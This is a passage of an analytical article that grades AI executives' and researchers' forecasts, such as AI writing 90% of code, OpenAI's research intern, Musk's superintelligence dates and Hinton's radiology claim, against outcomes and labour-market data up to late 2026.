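| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Miss, but hedged |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | True of some disciplines | Open |
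| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's own coding agents in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Likely, judging by Anthropic's figures | Probable hit |
| Musk, June 2025 | Digital superintelligence "this year" or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | AI still fails many research tasks | Almost certain miss |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Long tasks still need human help | Almost certain miss |
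| Altman, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it has one | Hit, by OpenAI's definition |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | AI proved major conjectures | Hit |

Excluding the one that is still open, four forecasts were right or probably right, and six were wrong or almost certainly will be. Musk made three of those six. The successful forecasts described a limited ability, such as doing an intern's work or holding an hour-long conversation. Most of the failed ones made an absolute claim, such as that AI would be smarter than any human or would write all of the code. An absolute forecast fails if AI remains poor at even one thing, and AI has improved unevenly.

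OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries is the only one that clearly erred on the low side. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes a conjecture that its models proved in October. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies two other central conjectures in the same field. The forecast set a minimum, so it still counts as correct, but anyone who took it as a central estimate would have expected much less.

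Eleven forecasts from seven sources are too few to give a reliable success rate. jessicata also points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. The Keenable collection can't be used to estimate the rate because it includes only failures. It lists 44 missed predictions about AI by 30 people since 1950, only two of which were too pessimistic.

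The list also leaves out good forecasts by less senior people. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. By February 2026 its estimate for Anthropic's best public model was well over eight hours. Schrittwieser made his prediction by extending METR's trend, and extending trends is the method that has done best in several of the older collections.

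The table has no forecast from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, because his dates are later. In 2025 he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, was three to five years away. His test is whether a system can come up with a theory like relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Altman said the same year that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gave no comparable test, so the two could easily disagree about whether his forecast came true.

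### Musk's moving date

Musk has kept pushing back his date for superhuman AI, though by fewer years than have passed since 2020. In 2020 he gave it up to five years, and in March 2024 he expected it in 2025. In June 2025 he said it might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that it might come by the end of the year and would come no later than 2027.

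Over those five and a half years, the latest date he allowed slipped by two and a half years. If he had always said "five years away", it would have slipped by five and a half. His AI forecasts have been less wrong so far than his forecast of a million robotaxis. The slip ratio is about 1.3 for his 2020 AI forecast and 1.5 for the one from March 2024, compared with at least 4.5 for the robotaxis. Both AI ratios will keep rising until the AI he described exists.

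Musk's 2025 definition was an AI "smarter than any human at anything". OpenAI's researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Those agents failed 75% of one kind of programming task in October 2026, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A system that fits Musk's definition would have to do that work better than the engineers who now do it.

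### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known capability forecast on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said AI was progressing fastest in programming. He thought it would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing practically all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

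Press coverage soon dropped the hedge from the second half of Amodei's forecast. Fortune (2025) quoted it correctly, but a photo caption in the same article had him saying that AI would be writing all code in a year. He did not hedge the first half in this way, so it is fair to treat it as a forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025.

He did not say whether he meant all the code in the world, the code that software companies use, or the code at Anthropic, where he had the best information. He also did not say what counts as code written. Programmers write many short scripts that they run once and throw away, and they usually leave these out when they talk about how much code they have written. The usual measure is merged code, which a company has accepted into the shared files its products run on.

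Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the forecast a little over seven months after Amodei made it. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, drew on Amodei's later remarks and on conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that Claude was writing around half of the merged code at Anthropic, and about 90% on a minority of teams.

| Whose code | AI's share around the deadline | Was Amodei right? |
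|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Roughly |
| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Code at other major companies | About 25–30% | No |

The last figure is Keenable's summary of public estimates, which companies measure in different ways. For a more careful study, *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the new Python functions that American programmers uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024, which is similar to Keenable's figure for a slightly later date. AI's share of the industry's code has almost certainly risen a great deal since then, but it would have had to triple within nine months for Amodei to be right about the industry.

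The broader reading fits what he said better than the one about Anthropic. He was describing what would happen to programmers in general, and an unqualified "the code" would be an odd way to refer to one company's code. jessicata's review grades the forecast as false "in the relevant sense". A commenter on that review adds that Anthropic might not be the most favourable place to test the forecast. Routine business software should be easier for AI to write than the novel programs an AI company needs, though Anthropic's staff have more reason than most to use Claude.

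Amodei judged his prediction more favorably. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood was more bothered by these statements than by the missed deadline, and concluded that people should put little trust in his offhand claims. It was still glad that he makes predictions, and asked for more with clearer criteria.

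The forecast did come true at Anthropic, about a year late. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). In the October filing for its share sale, the company reported that Claude was writing more than 90% of code contributions by September 2026. The filing does not define a contribution, as Montoro points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). If it means roughly the same as merged code, Claude passed 90% between 15 and 18 months after Amodei made the forecast. He had allowed six months at most, so the slip ratio is between 2.5 and 3.

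The size of his error in September 2025 depends on whether it is measured by the share of code written by AI or the share written by humans. He forecast that AI would write 90% of the code and it wrote 50%, so he was too high by a factor of 1.8, a log error of +0.26. But his forecast also implied that humans would write only 10%, which was too low by a factor of five. Log error works well for numbers of telephones because they aren't close to an upper limit. When a forecast is near 100%, the remaining share better shows how much still had to change.

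Even if AI did write 90% of the code, that would not mean it was doing 90% of the programmers' work. Redwood guessed that AI writing that share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. According to Anthropic's filing, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 10% of that, they were writing more than 4.5 times their entire daily output in 2024. They probably weren't, so the human share is probably well below 10%, but the two published figures are compatible with engineers writing as much code themselves as before while Claude adds much more.

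Readers have also mistaken the share of code written by AI for a share of engineers. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a widely shared post that made this mistake with the May figure. Amodei had complained of a similar mistake in September 2025, saying people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't dismissed 90% of its engineers.

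### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports a second goal, a "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle whole research projects by itself, by March 2028. These were targets rather than forecasts, and Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI might "totally fail".

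OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the result itself. OpenAI published the definition in the same announcement as the result, so it could have fitted the definition to what its agents could already do.

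Much of the evidence in the announcement is about how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and for each day of human work the agents did the equivalent of 3.1 working days. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents helpful, but they would also make heavy use of good tools that no one would call an intern. The results on task success are better evidence. From January to July, agents got better at tasks of several lengths, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

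OpenAI published more results in November, in *The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25% of programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for users.

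Those numbers can be consistent with the September announcement, because OpenAI's definition lets a person catch the agent's mistakes. Without any correction, an agent that fails more than half of its three-hour tasks would rarely finish a task of several days. If a three-day task consists of eight three-hour stretches, each with a 46% chance of success, and one failure ruins the whole task, the agent would finish about once in 500 attempts. Real tasks are more forgiving because an agent can notice a mistake and go back, but human help matters more. If a person corrected each stretch before the next began, the same agent could finish most of its tasks.

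The claim is reasonable under OpenAI's definition, since human interns also need supervision and many would fail at writing inference code. But someone who heard "intern" in 2025 and expected a model that could work alone on a project for a week would say the model fell short.

The goal for March 2028 is harder to meet by adjusting a definition, because handling a whole project includes choosing what to do and knowing when to give up. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI has about fifteen months left. If the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks keeps improving as it did from March to October, it will be close to its ceiling well before the deadline, but that rate doesn't measure planning. A drop in the number of times people intervene in tasks that last for days would be a more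 useful sign.

Anthropic's figures show the same trend as OpenAI's. Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from essentially zero in February, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. In its amended filing in November, Anthropic warned that progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI, a threshold in its own safety policy, could be imminent, as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports. The company based this warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Companies list risks generously in such filings because investors can sue over omissions, so "could be imminent" is a weaker claim than it sounds.

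### Nobel-level AI by early 2027

The most ambitious of the eleven forecasts is still open. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most fields, use a computer in every way a person can, and work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks. A few days later Amodei said, with 70 or 80% confidence, that it was two to four years away. His spoken forecast therefore ran to March 2029, about two years later than the written one, and left a 20 or 30% chance of missing even that date.

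A reader commenting on jessicata's review points out that this forecast is easy to misread. It requires an AI that can do what a Nobel laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not one that can make a discovery worth a Nobel Prize, which takes years. AI has met the forecast's standard in parts of mathematics, but its ability to do work lasting weeks is doubtful because agents still often need help within a day. If "early 2027" means the end of March, the companies have less than four months.

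Amodei considers his overall record good. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted how far ahead programming would be. That description fits his 2023 forecast. But an error of a year or two is at least twice as long as the period he allowed for AI to write 90% of the code, so his record on the general direction is little evidence that he can predict deadlines measured in months.

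### How outside forecasters did

Outsiders have made many forecasts of the same capabilities, and their errors depend heavily on the subject. For years, they have greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics.

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7% on it. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the chance at 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 2.3%.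 Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

FrontierMath shows how quickly such expectations can fail. In November 2024, Epoch AI released this benchmark of unpublished math problems that can take specialists hours or days. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, looked at some of the hardest and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Models then solved about 2% of the whole set. Within two months, OpenAI announced a model that solved about 24%. In mid-2025, Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, less than two years after Tao's prediction, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

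The researcher Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 in a public survey on 13 December 2024, a week before that jump from 2% to 24%. She expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark other than FrontierMath, and much too little revenue for the AI companies. She remarks that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful the systems are in practice. She had no model to sell, so her errors are hard to attribute to a stake in the outcome.

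Her forecasts for 2026 were again too low on mathematics. She expected models to score about 80% on the first three FrontierMath tiers by the end of the year, and her estimate of general progress implied a lower score on the harder Tier 4. By September, models had solved more than 97% of Tier 4. She was also about 80% confident that AI would not be able to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. The October proof shows that this forecast was too cautious.

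AI researchers' forecasts have also lagged behind progress. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues asked hundreds of researchers in 2016 when AI would be able to do various tasks. The median forecast for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, about three years later than it happened. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier, so at least one of the two forecasts was badly wrong.

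Outside mathematics, enthusiasts have often expected too much. One forecaster in jessicata's list predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard academic questions, but the best model in the review scored 37.2%. Another said that a particular Chinese agent was six months away from replacing half of all office workers. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks, which included writing long programs without bugs and understanding a new film well enough to explain its plot.

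The best-kept record of predictions by outsiders is in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by investors that ends with about ten predictions for the next year. It has graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting each partial hit as half, an analysis in July found that its predictions about research scored 63%, those about hardware 44% and those about investment 38%. In the latest year, only two of ten were full hits. The investors grade their own predictions but publish a reason for every verdict. They say that most of the misses were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that within a year a group would spend more than a billion dollars on training one model, which took a little longer.

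Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) falls between the two groups, because he wrote it soon after leaving OpenAI. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That forecast has a year left, but readers who checked the essay in 2026 generally found its forecasts of capability and data-centre spending on course. He was less accurate about competition, where he expected openly available models to fall far behind the leading companies' secret ones. The best open models, which come from China, are only months behind.

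The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 2%. Because this forecast is about deployment, its accuracy will not show whether the panel has learned from the institute's earlier underestimate of capability.

| Forecasters | Subject | Which way they erred |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's professionals, 2021 | School competition mathematics | Far too low |
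| Specialists and superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Far too low |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Benchmarks other than FrontierMath | Somewhat too high |
| Cotra, for 2026 | FrontierMath | Too low |
| Marcus, for 2025 | Ten varied hard tasks | Correct |

### Narayanan and Kapoor against the industry's leaders

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), written with Benedikt Ströbl, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the public gives industry insiders too much credit. Their first example of the industry's poor record is the self-driving car.

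Narayanan and his co-authors argue that the reasons for trusting insiders' forecasts are weak. Companies see their own models before anyone else does, but several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their work, so the lead is a few months at most and hardly matters for a forecast three years ahead. Insiders have technical expertise, but universities have as much, and extrapolating a trend requires little of it. Technical people may even forecast worse because they neglect business and social factors, such as whether the public will tolerate experiments on its roads. Narayanan and his co-authors also see a strong reason to doubt company leaders, who gain from saying things that suit their companies. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who promoted ever-larger models while OpenAI was raising money for them, and became more doubtful once he ran a smaller company that could not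 afford them.

Events since then, such as Amodei's claim that his forecast was "absolutely true" and OpenAI's late definition of an intern, support the point about incentives. Musk's dates for superhuman AI would have misled anyone who planned around them. Events also support the point about neglected social factors, because AI first wrote 90% of the code at a company whose staff build the AI.

The argument about private information looks weaker for short forecasts. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026. At that pace, someone who sees results three months early knows of a success rate about a third higher than the published one. OpenAI's forecast of discoveries in 2026 and its goal for the intern both covered less than fourteen months, and both succeeded. Anthropic's two-year forecast of powerful AI is the first good test of a longer forecast,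 but one case can't establish whether longer forecasts are generally reliable.

Lab leaders' incentives also became harder to judge in 2026. Huamani describes Amodei leading calls to slow AI development, and Europa Press quotes his company warning investors that faster progress could exceed its ability to measure the risks. Such warnings could also be marketing, since a frightening product sounds powerful. But outsiders with nothing to sell have begun to describe the same acceleration. For example, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that the abilities are becoming harder to measure.

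Distrusting the lab leaders doesn't settle whom to believe instead. Readers who relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists rather than Amodei in 2022 would have thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely, while those who listened to Marcus rather than Musk in 2024 would have done well. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested a systematic study of insiders' predictions over the previous ten years. A fair study would include successful forecasts as well as failures and score outsiders on the same questions.

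## What AI leaders and pioneers said would happen to jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a Toronto conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes him comparing a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object.

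The ten years end in 2026, and the United States has about 10% more radiologists than a decade ago. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and a fifth of those had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US government expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

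AI has still spread through radiology. Knowable Magazine describes the field as medicine's "hot spot" for AI and credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors' performance. He was roughly right about reading images, although a program that matches doctors on one kind of scan may not be able to read everything a hospital produces.

He was wrong about the job. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if software missed a diagnosis. Caseloads also rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging faster and cheaper. The founder of one company, Rad AI, says its software saves a radiologist close to an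 hour per shift. On a ten-hour shift, that would allow about 11% more work, which is less than the rise in caseloads.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis. He still thought the general direction was right, and said AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", as The Decoder reports. That clarification fits his prediction that software would be better at reading scans, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. Hospitals could safely follow that advice only if software was going to take over the whole job, which better scan reading doesn't imply.

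### Three uncertain steps

Hinton's advice needed three things to come true. The system had to work, hospitals had to adopt it, and they then had to need fewer doctors. A capability forecast needs only the first of these. The chance of all three is a product:

P(jobs go) = P(it works) × P(employers adopt it, if it works) × P(jobs go, if they adopt it)

Suppose a forecaster puts these at 80%, 60% and 50%. The product is 24%, so someone rightly confident about the technology should still think the job losses unlikely.

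Overconfidence also compounds. If a forecaster gives each of three steps a 90% chance when the true figure is 70%, the capability forecast, which covers only the first step, is 20 points too high. The job forecast, which requires all three, is 73%, more than double the correct 34%.

Each step also takes time, and a forecast's deadline has to allow for all of them. A five-year forecast of job losses fails if a system takes three years to work and employers take two more to buy it and another two to reorganise around it, even though every step eventually happens. Success at the first step can mislead people about the rest, as it did when Google's cars could drive themselves years before the public could hail one.

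Employers can stop hiring before AI can do the work, because they expect that it soon will. The forecast of fewer jobs would then come true without the first step, so multiplying the probabilities slightly understates its likelihood.

### Forecasts about office work

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk, according to Fortune (2026). The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast is still open. He repeated the warning about jobs in a January 2026 essay, which would move the deadline to January 2031 if the five years are counted from then. Fortune reports that he expected AI to displace only half of these workers in five years because he had allowed for slow adoption. The forecast is hard to score because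 he said "could" and gave no probability.

Amodei's forecast for entry-level white-collar job losses implies less unemployment than he predicted. By one recent count, the United States has about 32 million white-collar jobs. If a third are entry-level, losing half of those would put about 5 million people out of work, roughly 3% of a labour force of 170 million. Unemployment would rise from 4% to about 7%, even if none of them found another job. Reaching 10% would take about 10 million job losses. A broader definition of white-collar work would narrow the gap, but on this count his unemployment forecast also requires heavy losses among experienced or manual workers.

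Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has said that AI will be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months. Rogelberg (2026) reported this in late May 2026 in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, so the deadline is no later than November 2027. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true without anyone losing a job. It is still a bold claim, given how often OpenAI's agents failed at short research tasks in October.

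Sam Altman made a milder forecast in January 2025, writing on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did arrive, and by October 2025 Claude was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, but most companies were much further behind. In May 2026 Altman described business adoption as "still very early", according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026).

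| Forecast | Steps it needs | Last date allowed | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI reads scans better than radiologists | It works | 2026 | Roughly right |
| Hinton: stop training radiologists | All three | 2026 | Wrong |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | All three, but without job losses | End of 2025 | True of a few companies |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs, 10–20% unemployment | All three | May 2030 | Open |
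| Suleyman: AI able to automate most office work | It works | November 2027 | Open |

### What Altman and Amodei took back

On 26 May 2026 Altman told Matt Comyn, the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology when they launched ChatGPT but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He also said his "intuitions were just off", TechCentral reports.

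Altman retracted only an expectation about how many junior jobs would already be gone, for which he had given no figure. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes him as retracting projections that AI would wipe out whole categories of jobs, which goes further than the words it quotes. He had not been predicting permanent mass unemployment either. In June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that many jobs would go away but that people would always find new things to do. He also did not rule out the risk in the Comyn interview, adding that "it still may" happen.

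He based this partly on his own experience of letting AI answer his email and messages. He went back to writing them himself because he found that people care about dealing with each other. This is weak evidence because it is only one chief executive's experience.

Amodei did not say he had been wrong, but at an Anthropic event in New York on 5 May he argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper legal advice, for instance, might attract so many new clients that law firms need more lawyers.

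The number of jobs depends on whether demand keeps up:

jobs after / jobs before = growth in demand / growth in output per worker

If each worker produces ten times as much, demand has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. If it only triples, 70% of the jobs disappear. In radiology, demand easily kept pace with productivity because the software saved so little of each doctor's time.

Amodei seemed to see the difficulty. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". Amodei did not withdraw the 50% figure or the deadline. Later that month his co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale". Only Altman admitted he was wrong, although Rogelberg's article presents both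 chief executives as doing so.

The timing made people suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly planning to go public at valuations of around $1 trillion, and a company in that position has reason not to frighten voters and regulators. Briefs' *Sam Altman Just Walked Back His Biggest AI Prediction* (2026) dates OpenAI's filing to the Friday before the interview. Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon, which might have made a gentler message useful, but he says Amodei may simply have changed his mind.

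The share sales are a weak explanation on their own. Both companies had the same incentive, yet in the same week one played down the danger while the other repeated its warning. Investors might also like to hear that a product can replace a large part of the world's payroll. Altman's new position also agreed with most of the data available in May.

### The labour market in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, well under half the low end of Amodei's range. If it is still 4.0% in May 2030, his figures will have a log error of +0.4 to +0.7. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell from 4.1% in October because people left the labour force, as the economist Elise Gould points out in *A weakening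 labor market*.

A weak month for jobs doesn't show that AI caused the weakness. In 2025, a study by Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

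Employers increasingly blame AI for job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the cuts that American companies announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, companies attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). November had 20,992 of these cuts, more than 16 times October's figure. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that insurers and makers of consumer goods had joined technology companies in citing AI. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

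These numbers are small beside Amodei's forecast. The 142,393 cuts are less than 0.1% of the labour force, and announced cuts for all reasons were down 41% on the year before (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Attributing the cuts to AI is also unreliable. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cuts, and that companies also use layoffs to pay for AI.

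Layoffs may understate job losses, because a company can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend implied, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment grew by 4.4 million. The researchers think companies are hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them, but they warn that high interest rates and the pandemic hiring spree may account for some of the gap.

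The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 16% relative to less exposed work. Experienced workers in the exposed occupations saw no such fall. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, according to a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. AI may not have caused the whole gap, which narrows after allowing for education and began to open before generative AI.

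*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) seems to conflict with those findings. It found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result.

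Both results can be true, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a worse one or go back to university, and neither adds to unemployment. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that the rates at which people find and change jobs have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI. This also fits a market where getting a job is harder than keeping one.

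So the evidence gives some support to the first half of Amodei's forecast and almost none to the second. Even if AI caused the whole 16% fall, that is about a third of the 50% he forecast, and it occurred only in the most exposed occupations.

### Warnings that people act on

A warning can prompt action that prevents what it predicts. If Amodei persuades governments to subsidise junior jobs and employers to keep hiring graduates, unemployment may never reach 10%, and his forecast will look wrong even though the danger was real. Such action doesn't explain the low unemployment of 2026, because a year after his warning, Amodei and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, were still only recommending retraining and wage support.

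A wrong warning can also do harm if people believe it. Radiology residencies often last five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, the last trainees would have qualified in about 2021 or 2022. If careers last 30 years, the country would have lost roughly 15% of its radiologists since then, while caseloads grew. Hospitals ignored him, and radiology is still one of the most competitive specialities. But Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists may put students off and make the current shortage worse.

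Office work could go the same way. If students avoid programming because they expect AI to take the jobs, there will be fewer applicants for the jobs that remain. That would hold down graduate unemployment, but it would rise if employers stopped training juniors for the same reason. The unemployment rate in 2030 will not be enough to show whether Amodei misjudged the technology or his prediction changed people's behaviour.

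## Why creators miss in both directions, and how to correct for it

Creators' forecasts for technologies from the telephone to Claude have missed by as little as a few per cent and as much as a factor of more than two thousand. In the table, a positive log error means the forecast was too high, and a slip ratio above 1 means the wait was longer than forecast.

| Forecast | Public or private | Size or date | Direction | Log error or slip ratio |
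|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison: a talking doll by Christmas 1878 | Public | Date | Overshoot | Slip of 12 or more |
| Hubbard, 1879: 100,000 telephones "soon" | Public | Size | Close | +0.22 or −0.07 |
| IBM, about 1950: thirty customers for a scientific computer | Private | Size | Overshoot | +0.20 |
| IBM: five orders for that computer on one sales trip | Private | Size | Undershoot | −0.56 |
| AT&T: a million Picturephones by 1980 | Public | Size | Overshoot | +3.3 or more |
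| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972: nuclear capacity in 2000 | Public | Size | Overshoot | +0.9 to +1.2 |
| Motorola, 1980: mobile phones in ten markets in 2000 | Public | Size | Undershoot | −2.0 to −2.2 |
| International Energy Agency (outside expert), 2010: solar capacity in 2024 | Public | Size | Undershoot | −1.0 |
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people in self-driving cars | Public | Date | Overshoot | Slip of 1.6 |
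| Memphis Meats, 2016: its first products | Public | Date | Overshoot | Slip of 1.5 |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | Public | Date | Overshoot | None, since their number rose |
| Waymo, 2018: a million trips a day | Public | Size | Overshoot | +2.8 |
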